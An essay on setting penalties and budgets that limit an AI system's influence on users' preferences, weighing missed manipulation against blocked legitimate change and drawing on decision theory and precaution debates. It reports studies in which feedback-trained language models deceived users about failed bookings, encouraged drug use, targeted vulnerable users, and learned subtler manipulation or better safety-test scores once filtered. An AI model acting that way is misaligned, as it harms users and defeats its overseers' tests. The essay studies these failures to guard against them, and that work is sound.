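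Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines. His example is a loan dataset whose published costs include the lost profit when a bank turns away a good customer, but omit the profit when it accepts one. Similarly, if a designer compares manipulated users with people who never had the system, but compares users who missed a lesson with pupils of an ideal tutor, the designer will overestimate the cost of the missed lesson and set k too low.

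The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds stop guaranteeing error rates when a classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Poor calibration matters more as k grows. Confusing a 1% risk with a 3% risk changes the decision at k = 99 but not at k = 1.

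### Where the probability comes from

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides from ambiguous evidence whether something is present. Here, each influence gets a score for how manipulative it looks. Manipulative influences tend to score higher than legitimate ones, but their scores overlap, and the designer has to pick a cutoff. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015) that the best cutoff depends on how much the scores overlap, how common each kind of influence is and what each outcome is worth.

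Write α for the base rate, the share of all influences that are manipulative. The expected harm per influence is

αk × (share of manipulation missed) + (1 − α) × (share of legitimate change blocked)

Suppose a fraction α of influences are manipulative, and missing one is k times as bad as blocking a legitimate influence. Expected loss is lowest if the system blocks an influence whenever its score is more than (1 − α)/(αk) times as likely for a manipulative influence as for a legitimate one. With k = 9 and α = 5%, this threshold is about 2.1, so the system should block only when the score is clearly more likely for a manipulative influence. With α = 20%, the threshold is 0.44, so the system should also block some influences whose scores are slightly more likely for a legitimate one.

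Moving the cutoff reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a score that separates manipulation from legitimate change better than distance from a baseline does. A developer whose score separates them poorly may gain more by improving the score than by refining k.

If k itself is uncertain, the designer should average k and then compute the threshold. If k is equally likely to be 4 or 14, the average is 9, which gives a threshold of 10%. Averaging the two separate thresholds, 20% and 6.7%, gives 13.3%, which is too lenient. Lynn and colleagues find something similar for a commuter who looks at the sky to decide whether to cycle, where the best cutoff for rain of average unpleasantness isn't halfway between the best cutoffs for light and heavy rain.

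### A thousand influences

In this invented example, an unrestrained system would exert 1,000 influences, 50 of them manipulative and 950 legitimate. A lenient penalty stops 60% of the manipulation and blocks 2% of the legitimate changes. A moderate one stops 80% and blocks 10%, and a strict one stops 95% and blocks 40%.

| Setting | Manipulations missed | Legitimate changes blocked | Total harm | Total harm at k = 9 |
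|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50 | 0 | 50k | 450 |
| Lenient | 20 | 19 | 20k + 19 | 199 |
| Middle | 10 | 95 | 10k + 95 | 185 |
| Strict | 2.5 | 380 | 2.5k + 380 | 402.5 |
| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

Moving from the lenient penalty to the middle one prevents 10 more manipulations and blocks 76 more legitimate changes, or 7.6 for each manipulation prevented. Moving from the middle penalty to the strict one prevents another 7.5 manipulations and blocks another 285 legitimate changes, or 38 for each. So of the three penalties, lenient is best for k below 7.6, middle from 7.6 to 38, and strict above 38. Having no penalty is better than all three if k is below about 0.6, and blocking everything is best only if k exceeds 228.

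The threshold rule gives the same answers when applied to the extra influences that each step blocks. Of the 86 influences that the middle penalty blocks but the lenient one doesn't, 10 (11.6%) are manipulative. This is above the 10% threshold for k = 9, so moving from lenient to middle is worthwhile. Of the extra 292.5 that the strict penalty blocks, only 2.6% are manipulative, so a designer with k = 9 should stop at the middle penalty.

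A penalty can be set at the right strength and still block mostly legitimate changes. The middle setting blocks 135 influences, 95 of them legitimate. Under the strict setting, almost nine in ten blocked influences are legitimate. A developer who judges a penalty by how often its blocks were justified will therefore set it too low whenever k is high.

Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 influences are manipulative and each setting stops and blocks the same percentages as before. The lenient setting misses 80 manipulations and blocks 16 legitimate changes, the middle setting misses 40 and blocks 80, and the strict setting misses 10 and blocks 320. The switching points fall to 1.6 and 8. A designer with k = 9 should now choose the strict setting, even though nobody's values have changed and the penalty separates manipulation from teaching no more accurately than before.

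The base rate also affects the probability that a particular message is manipulative. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when a classifier moves to a new population, provided that each kind of case looks the same as before. For example, if a message has a 10% probability of being manipulative where the base rate is 5%, its probability is about 35% where the base rate is 20%.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of leading language models, found that base rates of manipulation varied widely between scenarios and prompts. The most extreme rates came from prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation, and deployed systems don't typically use such prompts. Tests that measured one kind of manipulation in one environment systematically missed the main pattern. A developer who measures the base rate in a customer-service test and applies it to a companion chatbot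 could easily pick the wrong row of the table.

### Capping one error instead

A designer who can't settle on k might prefer to limit the rate of one error and minimize the rate of the other. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this approach for hypothesis tests in papers published in 1928 and 1933. The limit is usually 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of classification methods, contrasts the approach with cost-based rules, which require someone to state the costs.

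In the invented example, a designer who will accept missing at most 20% of manipulation should choose the middle penalty, because the strict one also qualifies but blocks more legitimate change. If the limit is tightened to 10%, only the strict penalty qualifies, and blocked legitimate changes rise from 95 to 380. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates that the error without a limit can become large, using data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

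Using a fixed limit still involves a judgment about how serious each error is. If 50 of 1,000 influences are manipulative, choosing strict over middle makes sense only if k is above 38. If 200 are manipulative, k only needs to be above 8. A fixed limit therefore implies different values of k in places with different base rates, and a designer who adopts 5% by convention may never notice. The limit is useful because it doesn't require a base rate, which may be the hardest number to obtain.

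Meeting a limit also takes more data than one might expect. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a cutoff in each that kept the measured error at or below 5%. Only about half of the classifiers had a true error below 5%, because chance makes the measured rate too low about as often as too high. Their method uses a stricter cutoff to leave a margin for chance.

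By their formula, a designer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of manipulative influences get through needs at least 59 confirmed cases of manipulation not used in training. With exactly 59, the cutoff has to catch all of them. The 1,000 influences in the example contain only 50 manipulative ones, and at that 5% base rate, someone would have to examine about 1,200 to find 59.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* adds the option of leaving some cases undecided, which can reduce both errors among the rest. An assistant might do this by asking a user whether she wants advice about her marriage before offering any. A training penalty has no equivalent, since applying it doesn't involve examining individual cases.

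### λ as a price

A training penalty subtracts from a system's score according to how much it influences users, rather than sorting influences into blocked and allowed. Let W(D) be the most value the system can deliver while moving users a distance D from the baseline. A penalized system picks the D that maximizes W(D) − λD. If each further unit of influence adds less value than the last, the system increases D until the next unit would add exactly λ. The penalty strength λ is therefore the minimum value a unit of influence must add for the system to exert it.

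An influence budget sets a limit instead, so the problem is to maximize W(D) with D no greater than B. The Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for such problems, converts this limit into a penalty per unit of influence. The penalty that leads to the same choice as the budget equals the value that one more unit of allowed influence would add.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W(D) = 12D − D². At λ = 4 the system chooses D = 4, because additional influence there adds value at a rate of 4, which matches the penalty. A budget of 4 produces the same choice, and raising it to 4.1 adds about 0.4 of value. A λ of 8 corresponds to a budget of 2.

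The cost ratio k compares two harms and has no units, while the penalty strength λ is an amount of value per unit of distance. If a developer starts measuring engagement in hours instead of minutes, λ has to shrink by a factor of 60 to have the same effect, but k stays the same. Doubling k also doesn't necessarily double λ. To find λ for a given k, the developer trains systems at several strengths, counts both kinds of error for each, and picks the strength with the lowest total harm. The invented example does this with three strengths.

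Kanwal and Tran cap the total distance at B and the distance at any single step at δmax. Together the two limits act like a penalty whose strength varies over time, with a base amount at every step and an extra amount at steps where δmax would otherwise be exceeded. Kanwal and Tran don't say how large B or δmax should be or which baseline to use, and they call these open research questions that involve both facts and values. A designer could calibrate B in the same way as λ, by training with several settings of B and counting the errors.

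Kanwal and Tran introduce δmax as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but their formula limits how far from the baseline a person may be at each step. With δmax = 1, a user who drifts by 0.1 per week breaks the limit in the eleventh week, but with δmax = 3, the system may move someone by 3 overnight. A speed limit would cap the change in distance from one step to the next.

Adding up distances over time also penalizes lasting changes heavily. A pupil who comes to love mathematics in the first week and stays 2 units from the baseline for 50 weeks uses 100 units of the budget. If a gambling app pushes someone 10 units from the baseline for five weeks and they then recover, they use 50. This kind of budget therefore penalizes good teaching heavily, because its effects tend to last.

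### When a penalty and a budget give different behavior

Matching λ to B requires knowing W. If the designer is unsure how much value influence adds, or if users differ, the two rules give different results. The next table keeps λ = 4 and B = 4 but changes the value of the first unit of influence, which was 12 before.

| Value of the first unit | Influence under the penalty | Influence under the budget |
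|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |

Economists have studied the same choice for pollution, where a regulator can tax emissions or cap them. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates his result from 1974. With full information, a tax and a cap can achieve the same thing. With uncertain costs, a tax fixes what the last unit of pollution control costs and lets the quantity vary, while a cap fixes the quantity and lets the cost vary. The tax is better if the harm from each extra unit of pollution is fairly constant, and the cap is better if it rises steeply. (More exactly, what matters is whether it rises faster than the cost of prevention.)

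For a single user, the harm probably does rise steeply with the size of the change, which favors a budget. A slight change in someone's taste in music hardly matters, but a conversion like Bob's does. Across a large population, slightly nudging one more person may do about as much harm as nudging the one before, which favors a price. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) strengthens the case for caps. It finds that if regulators can't even assign probabilities to how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises, the best cap is strictly more efficient than the best tax. This result assumes some caution, because Hill evaluates each policy by the worst case among the probabilities considered. Still, a developer who has never measured what legitimate influence is worth probably faces the same kind of uncertainty as those regulators.

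A pollution tax lets a factory pollute more when cleaning up is expensive, which is useful because the expense is real. But the value in an AI system's objective may be an effect of the system's own influence. Bob rates conspiracy theories highly because the system converted him, so a fixed penalty allows the most influence where conversion works best. A budget is therefore safer when a system can inflate its own measure of value, while a penalty suits a system whose value comes from something users' new tastes can't alter, such as an independent exam.

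A designer can also combine a price with limits on quantity. Weitzman notes that the combination must do at least as well as either alone, since each is a special case of it. An assistant could face a modest penalty for ordinary influence and a ceiling on influence that no gain in engagement can raise.

Penalties and budgets can differ even without uncertainty. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple problem in which every fixed penalty either fails to enforce the limit or restricts far more than the limit requires. Influence can behave this way when a small push achieves little and a large one achieves a lot. Suppose W(D) = D², and the system can move the user by anything from 0 to 10. If λ is below 10, the system moves the user all the way, and if λ is above 10, it does nothing. A budget of 4 would seem to hold the movement to 4.

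Even then, the result depends on how the designer measures distance. Kanwal and Tran compare average preferences, so a 40% chance of moving someone by 10 counts the same as moving them by 4 for certain. But the expected value of the first is 40, and that of the second is 16. A system that maximized value within this budget would therefore choose a chance of complete conversion over a certain but smaller change. The designer could prevent this by limiting the distance in every possible outcome, not just on average.

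Ramirez and colleagues also raise a practical objection to fixed penalties. A penalty strength doesn't specify how much of something is acceptable, so developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error. In one of their examples, finding the penalty that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven training runs. They illustrate an alternative in which developers set the limit and the penalty adjusts automatically during training, rising while the system exceeds the limit and falling while it is below. It is also easier to hold someone to a stated limit, because raising B is a visible decision to allow more influence, whereas lowering λ can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits only for requirements that aren't negotiable, and they acknowledge that a system can satisfy a limit in training and break it afterwards.

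### A strong penalty on a wrong forecast

Both λ and B apply to distance from a baseline forecast by the preference-dynamics model. If that model is wrong, changing the penalty strength can't correct the error.

Let x be how far a user's preferences move over a year and b the value that each unit of movement brings the system. Let m be the drift that the model predicts without the system. With a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, the system maximizes

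bx − (λ/2)(x − m)²

An extra bit of movement adds b and costs λ(x − m). Setting the two equal gives

x = m + b/λ

As λ grows, b/λ shrinks toward zero and x approaches m. The formula does not include the user's true drift. Suppose the user would have moved by 0.3, perhaps by gradually taking an interest in politics, and set b = 1. The table shows where the user ends up.

| λ | Model predicts 0 | Model predicts 0.3 (correct) | Model predicts 0.6 |
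|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

When the model predicts no drift, any growth in the user's interest in politics is counted as the system's own influence, so a strong penalty leads the system to counteract that growth and keep the interest almost unchanged. When the model predicts a drift of 0.6, a strong penalty leads the system to push the user's interest about twice as far as it would have gone on its own. At λ = 100 the recorded influence, x − m, is 0.01 in all three columns, but the real influence is −0.29, +0.01 and +0.31.

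With the forecast of 0, one penalty strength, λ of about 3.3, happens to give the right answer because the system's push exactly offsets the model's mistake. Nobody could find that value without knowing the true drift, and any stronger penalty makes the result worse. With the forecast of 0.6, no penalty strength brings the user back to 0.3, because the system gains from any extra movement and isn't penalized for the first 0.6.

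The same problem arises when the penalty is proportional to distance instead of its square. Once λ exceeds b, the system moves the user exactly to m, as it does with a budget of zero. The problem also remains when the model's predictions are right only on average. If one user would have drifted by 0 and another by 0.6, and the model predicts 0.3 for both, a strong penalty pushes the first user forward and holds the second back.

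### Training against the measure

A convenient way to estimate the percentages in the thousand-influence example is to measure them on an existing system. A developer could collect the system's influences, have people label them, and count how many of the manipulative ones a penalty would discourage. Those figures will probably be too optimistic for the next system.

The existing system produced its manipulation without regard to the penalty. Training a new one against the penalty rewards whatever still earns value at a low measured distance, including any manipulation that the measure fails to register. Suppose that, of the 50 manipulative influences, the distance measure registers 40 and overlooks 10. On the old system the miss rate is 20%. Training removes the 40, and the system may learn to use the overlooked kind in their place. If it ends up producing 50 of those, the miss rate is 100%,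 and the total harm at k = 9 is 545 instead of the expected 185. (These numbers are invented too, and the replacement might be only partial.)

Early evidence for this kind of substitution comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned, for example, to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had gone through. The researchers then used other language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained models learned subtler manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests.

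Averages can also hide this behavior. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models still learned to recognize and exploit them while treating everyone else properly. A test on 50 users chosen at random from such a population has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended these experiments to 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users would reward harmful advice and half would not. They graded the results with a separate language model not used in training, so that a model couldn't score well just by having learned to suit the judge it trained on. They also checked the grades against three human raters.

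Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would learn to exploit vulnerable users. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which predicted exploitation well when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice about risky behavior. Model size didn't predict exploitation consistently either. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84) and more when giving general advice (+0.81). One mid-sized model acting as a life coach showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of training and then a sharp increase, so a developer who measured its error rates halfway through would have passed it.

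The training method mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues used one that reinforces only what a model already tends to produce, so the model's earlier safety training limited what it could learn. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large batch, which lets a rare harmful strategy enter training if it earns a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that larger models could earn high ratings with much less harmful advice, so substitution isn't inevitable when an honest strategy earns similar ratings.

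Neither study trained a model against an influence penalty, and both used simulated users and models that are small by current standards. The judges that filtered the training data are the closest thing to a penalty in either study. The results don't show how far a miss rate would rise, but they are good reason to measure it again after each round of training, on the newly trained system and with a test that training didn't use. Even a separate test gradually becomes less useful, because a developer who keeps adjusting λ until the test results look good is optimizing against that test too.

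### What a designer would have to measure

To use the rule, a designer needs the base rate of manipulation in each setting where people will use the system, including among its most vulnerable users. The designer also needs to measure both error rates in systems trained at several penalty strengths. The labels separating manipulation from legitimate change must be based on something other than distance, or the test will repeat the penalty's mistakes. Human raters could label some cases from transcripts, and interviews could help show whether users understood what had changed their views.

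Some manipulative messages have no effect, so a designer needs the frequency of manipulation to count misses and its effects to estimate how bad each miss is. Akbulut and colleagues measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and its effect on people. Their experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India.

Measuring the true drift requires a comparison group of randomly chosen people who go without the system long enough to show how preferences change in its absence. This is straightforward for a new tutoring app but harder for a social media feed, since people without the feed still talk to people who use it. Such a group gives a good estimate of the average drift but a poor one of any one person's drift, so a model that passes this check could still push some users' preferences forward and hold others' back.

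Experiments alone cannot supply k, because it depends on how much people value what they lose through each error, but a rough figure may be enough. In the thousand-influence example, a designer with k = 5 should choose the lenient penalty if the base rate is 5% and the middle one if it is 20%. With k = 20, the choice is the middle penalty at 5% and the strict one at 20%. With k = 50, it is the strict penalty at both rates. A designer who is confident only that k is between 10 and 35 already has enough to choose among the three penalties, and would learn more from a better estimate of the base rate than from further argument about k.

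## The case for erring on the side of caution

A designer with estimates of the base rate, the error rates and k can pick the penalty with the lowest expected harm. Many people would still set it higher, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. Their argument has four premises:

- Manipulated people often can't tell, so they rarely complain.
- Some preference shifts are hard to reverse.
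- One penalty setting reaches everyone who uses the system, perhaps millions of people, so its mistakes are correlated.
- Nobody knows how large the harm is.

The conclusion is that designers should penalize influence more than their best estimate of expected cost recommends.

The premises about complaints and reversibility don't quite support that conclusion. If victims stay silent, a designer who counts complaints will underestimate manipulation, and if its effects last, k is higher than it looks. These are good reasons to correct the estimate, but not to add further caution once it is corrected. Correlated mistakes and unknown harms might justify further caution, given an extra assumption about how to treat risk.

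### Do people notice?

People are bad at noticing that someone has altered their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by citing details found only in the face they had rejected.

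People also often fail to notice when their stated opinions have been altered. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers to moral questions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

Both experiments test whether people spot a switched record of something they decided minutes earlier. An AI system would change someone gradually, over months, usually with no record to compare against. That probably makes the change harder to notice, though friends may remember what the person used to think.

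Complaints undercount manipulation, but this is a weaker reason for strictness than it seems. Someone who can't tell that a feed changed her views may also be unable to tell that a good teacher did, and complaints probably undercount blocked legitimate change even more.

### How long does influence last?

The evidence on how long persuasion lasts is mixed. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomized the television advertising in a race for governor of Texas (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The ads shifted voters' preferences considerably, but the effect faded within days. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a language model argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed (*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, 2024). Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and it had not recovered two months later.

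In these two studies, the change that lasted came from evidence and argument. Two studies are weak evidence, but if the effects of good arguments last longer than those of slogans, a penalty on lasting change will fall mostly on legitimate change. Covert influence may also be weaker than people fear. In one recent experiment, eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot barely changed people's political views. But the effects of a companion app that someone talks to every night have no time to fade, and no experiment has followed people through years of such use.

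A short-lived shift in preferences can still do permanent damage if the person acts on it. Someone who is enthusiastic about a fraudulent investment for only a week can lose a pension, though the same enthusiasm for a brand of soap would cost almost nothing. This suggests judging reversibility by what people could do before the shift wears off, rather than by how long it lasts.

### Correlated mistakes and unknown harms

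Suppose a system has a million users, and each has a 1% chance of converting as Bob did, so the expected number of conversions is 10,000. If the chances are independent, the actual number will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If everything depends on one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that nobody converts and a 1% chance that all million do.

Correlation therefore matters only if a million conversions do more than 100 times the harm of 10,000, or if the designer is averse to large losses as such. The first condition is plausible for political views, since a converted majority can change the law and leaves fewer people to object, but much less plausible for taste in music. Real systems probably fall between the two extremes. The models that Williams and colleagues trained exploited vulnerable users and treated everyone else properly, so a shared flaw would harm many people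 with the same weakness rather than the whole population.

Strict settings make correlated mistakes too. A penalty that discourages one assistant from teaching well discourages every copy of it.

A designer who is merely unsure how large the harm is should use the average value of k, as the threshold rule requires. A more cautious designer would treat the highest plausible k as the true one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two ways to justify that sort of pessimism. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who can't assign precise probabilities should act as if the unfavorable ones were true. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

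People can reasonably take either attitude toward their own lives. But uncertainty about manipulation doesn't by itself justify more or less caution, because the value of the blocked changes is just as uncertain.

### Harm on both sides

The main objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent rather than too strict. The principle calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Because regulating and not regulating both carry risks, he argues, the principle forbids both.

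Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) describes two ways a precaution can do harm. It can take away benefits, as when lengthy testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. It can also create substitute risks. For example, strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may raise costs so much that people dig private wells, which can contain more arsenic than the water they drank before.

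Suppose a man who smokes a pack a day uses a health assistant to keep his blood pressure down, and he hasn't asked about quitting. If the assistant persuaded him to quit, he would stop wanting something he now wants every hour. That is a large change from the inaction baseline, meaning what he would want if the assistant did nothing. Under a strict penalty, the assistant learns to discuss salt and exercise but not cigarettes. This avoids manipulating him, but he may die because he keeps smoking.

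The precautionary premises also apply to the smoker, except the one about unknown harm, because researchers have thoroughly measured the harm of smoking. He can't complain about a conversation that never took place, lung damage is hard to reverse, and the same setting keeps the assistant from speaking up with every other smoker. There is also a substitute risk, since he may take his questions to a chatbot with no penalty on influence.

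A rule against any setting that might seriously harm users would forbid the strict penalty because of the risk to this patient. It would also forbid a lenient penalty, which might let an assistant frighten or deceive another patient, and every setting in between, since each carries some of both risks.

Sunstein also asks why such an unhelpful principle appeals to people, and two of his answers apply well to influence penalties. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they hardly notice a benefit that never arrives. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. An inaction baseline can build in the same assumption by treating whatever a person would have wanted anyway as safe, even when, as with the smoker, nicotine did much to shape what he wants.

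Defenders of precaution reply that this objection misrepresents their position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are typically unequal. This is a fair answer for asbestos but not for the smoker, whose possible loss is as serious as anything the penalty might prevent.

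### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) repeats Gardiner's example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B is the sensible choice.

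Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, recommends maximin only when the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the rejected options could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Preference manipulation meets some of these conditions better than others.

Probabilities are insecure, or unreliable, for the effects of years of daily use, which nobody has observed. They are more secure for what a system does in a conversation, because developers can test that. Sunstein calls the middle ground bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies within a known range. A designer with only a rough range for k is in a similar position and may still know enough to choose a penalty.

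The case for caution is stronger when people have little to gain from an AI changing their preferences. This is true of a shopping assistant, whose customers lose almost nothing if it leaves their tastes alone. It is clearly not true of tutors, therapists and health assistants, because much of their purpose is to change people for the better.

Some manipulation could have unacceptable outcomes such as addiction, ruin or suicide, though most of it won't. The case for caution also requires that the cautious option guarantee an outcome the chooser can accept, and it doesn't do that for the smoker.

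Manipulation of individuals is clearly a realistic threat, since models have learned to encourage drug use in simulated users who wanted encouragement. There is much less evidence that AI could convert a whole society to new preferences.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes Gardiner's rule more strictly, as applying only when the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe. A strong influence penalty doesn't meet this condition because it can push users toward a mistaken forecast, so the setting that looks safest may have a worst case of its own.

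Gardiner's conditions all hold only for a fairly small class of systems, such as a companion app that earns more when lonely users become dependent on it, and only if the penalty measures dependence properly. For these systems, weighing expected harms against expected benefits would probably favor a strict penalty anyway, since the harm is large and the lost benefit small. Steel and Sunstein both object that the conditions make the decision too easy, because nearly every decision rule favors preventing a catastrophe when doing so sacrifices almost nothing. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, using examples from navigation to argue that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

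Outside that class, two cautious rules can disagree. Maximin looks only at the worst outcome. Minimax regret looks at how far each choice could fall short of the best available one, so it counts forgone benefits. Here are invented scores for two settings of a health assistant:

| | If its influence is mostly manipulative | If its influence is mostly legitimate | Worst score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
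| Strict penalty | −10 | −65 | −65 | 65 |
| Lenient penalty | −70 | 0 | −70 | 60 |

People who advise caution with this assistant need to specify which kind they mean, because two cautious decision rules lead to different penalties. Maximin favors the strict penalty, which avoids the worst possible outcome of −70. Minimax regret favors the lenient penalty, because it could turn out at most 60 worse than the strict one, while the strict one could turn out 65 worse than the lenient one.

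Sunstein suggests a more practical test for cases where probabilities are missing, which is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones and how much we would give up to avoid it. A regulator can often answer both questions roughly. The answers support strictness for the companion app, but in the smoker's case they support letting the assistant speak.

### Proportionate and consistent

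Steel instead requires that precautions be proportionate to the threat, which he divides into two demands. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means that, among consistent precautions, the one with smaller downsides is preferable.

The rule "if a setting might lead to serious lasting harm, don't use it" rules out a lenient setting because of manipulation and a strict one because of the smoker, so it fails the consistency test and can't justify either. One could rescue the rule by counting only the harm that the system actively causes. Steel rejects a similar move in medicine, where a doctor gives antibiotics to prevent infection and treats the growth of resistant bacteria as a separate matter. There is no good reason to leave out a precaution's side effects when they are plausible and serious.

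A narrower version does better: "if there is evidence that an assistant changes health decisions by lying, threatening or exploiting distress, penalize those methods." Penalizing lies doesn't require lying, and the assistant can still explain honestly what smoking does. The narrower version also satisfies efficiency, since it prevents much of the same harm while blocking less advice. But it can't catch manipulation that nobody has learned to recognize, and catching that is the main reason to penalize distance. A designer might therefore keep a light penalty on distance as well.

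Proportionality also guards against applying the same caution several times. According to the review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel's own scheme counts harms two or three times because it lets precaution influence the science, the choice of decision rule and the decision. The same mistake can happen with influence penalties. With a 5% base rate of manipulation and k = 9, the best cutoff blocks an influence if its score is at least 2.1 times as likely for manipulation as for legitimate change. Suppose one team doubles the odds of manipulation to be safe, another doubles k, and a third halves the resulting cutoff. The cutoff falls to 0.26, so the system blocks influences even when their scores are nearly four times as likely for legitimate change as for manipulation, a level of strictness nobody chose. It would be better to use honest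 estimates throughout and add the margin once, at the end, where others can see it.

### Caution as a point on a frontier

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), an economics working paper from June, bears on how large the margin should be. It studies the general problem of relying on an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the designer's. In its medical example, treating a patient scores +1 if the patient benefits and −1 if the patient is harmed, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients, and the AI can work that out.

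An aligned AI picks the patients who would benefit, while a misaligned one uses the same knowledge to pick those who would be harmed. The designer gives the worst case a weight η between 0 and 1, and the best case a weight of 1 − η. Each η gives a design on a frontier, the set of designs where the best case can't get better without the worst case getting worse.

Take 36 patients of whom 16 would benefit, and a fairly cautious designer with η = 5/8:

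| Design | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with unrestricted information | 16 | +16 | −16 | −4 |
| AI with restricted information | 6 | +6 | −2 | +1 |

In the last design, the AI receives information too coarse to identify any patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefit, but it can still identify patients who are certain to benefit. So even a misaligned AI that treats six patients will help two of them, and the cautious designer does better using the AI than refusing it.

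Limiting only the number of treatments doesn't achieve this. If the AI's information is unrestricted, each unit gained in the best case comes with a unit lost in the worst case, however many patients the designer allows the AI to treat. The ratio is exactly one to one because benefit and harm are scored equally. Restricting what the AI knows improves this ratio.

Strictness also varies by group. Fudenberg and Liang consider three age groups in which 1/10, 7/10 and 4/9 of patients would benefit. As η rises, the designer stops relying on the AI for the groups in that order. The further a group's share is from one half, the sooner this happens, because the AI's judgment is most useful where the designer is least sure what to do.

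With preference penalties too, caution is a quantity that someone has to choose and defend, rather than a rule that settles the matter. The penalty strength λ and the influence budget B resemble the limit on treatments because they restrict how much influence the system has, not how it uses that influence. Tightening them may therefore sacrifice too much benefit for the protection it gives users. Restricting the system's information might work better. A shopping assistant that can't tell which customers are lonely can't single them out, though a therapy chatbot can hardly work without that information.

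In the model, a designer can also distrust the AI and still act. When most patients in a group would benefit from treatment, a designer who distrusts the AI treats everyone. Nearly all smokers would benefit from quitting, so the cautious design is an assistant that gives them all the same honest, doctor-approved encouragement and cannot choose the wording or the audience. An influence penalty with an inaction baseline would discourage this design along with the dangerous ones.

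Other parts of the model don't transfer to preference change. The designer knows how often treatment helps each group, but no one has comparable figures for changes in what people want. Whether a treatment helps or harms a patient doesn't depend on what the patient thinks afterwards, whereas Bob's conversion changes the standard by which he judges it. Auditors can count treatments, but they have to estimate distance from a baseline with a model that may be wrong. The misaligned AI in the paper does as much damage as it can. A system trained for engagement has no such aim and harms people only when that increases engagement, so the worst case on the frontier is probably too pessimistic for it. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work.

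### Starting strict and relaxing later

If nobody can determine in advance how strict the penalty should be, a natural compromise is to start with a strong one and relax it as evidence comes in. Regulators do something similar with chemicals. Toxicologists usually set the limit for humans at one hundredth of the dose that proved acceptable in animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such margins as precautionary defaults, assumptions that regulators should replace once they have adequate information.

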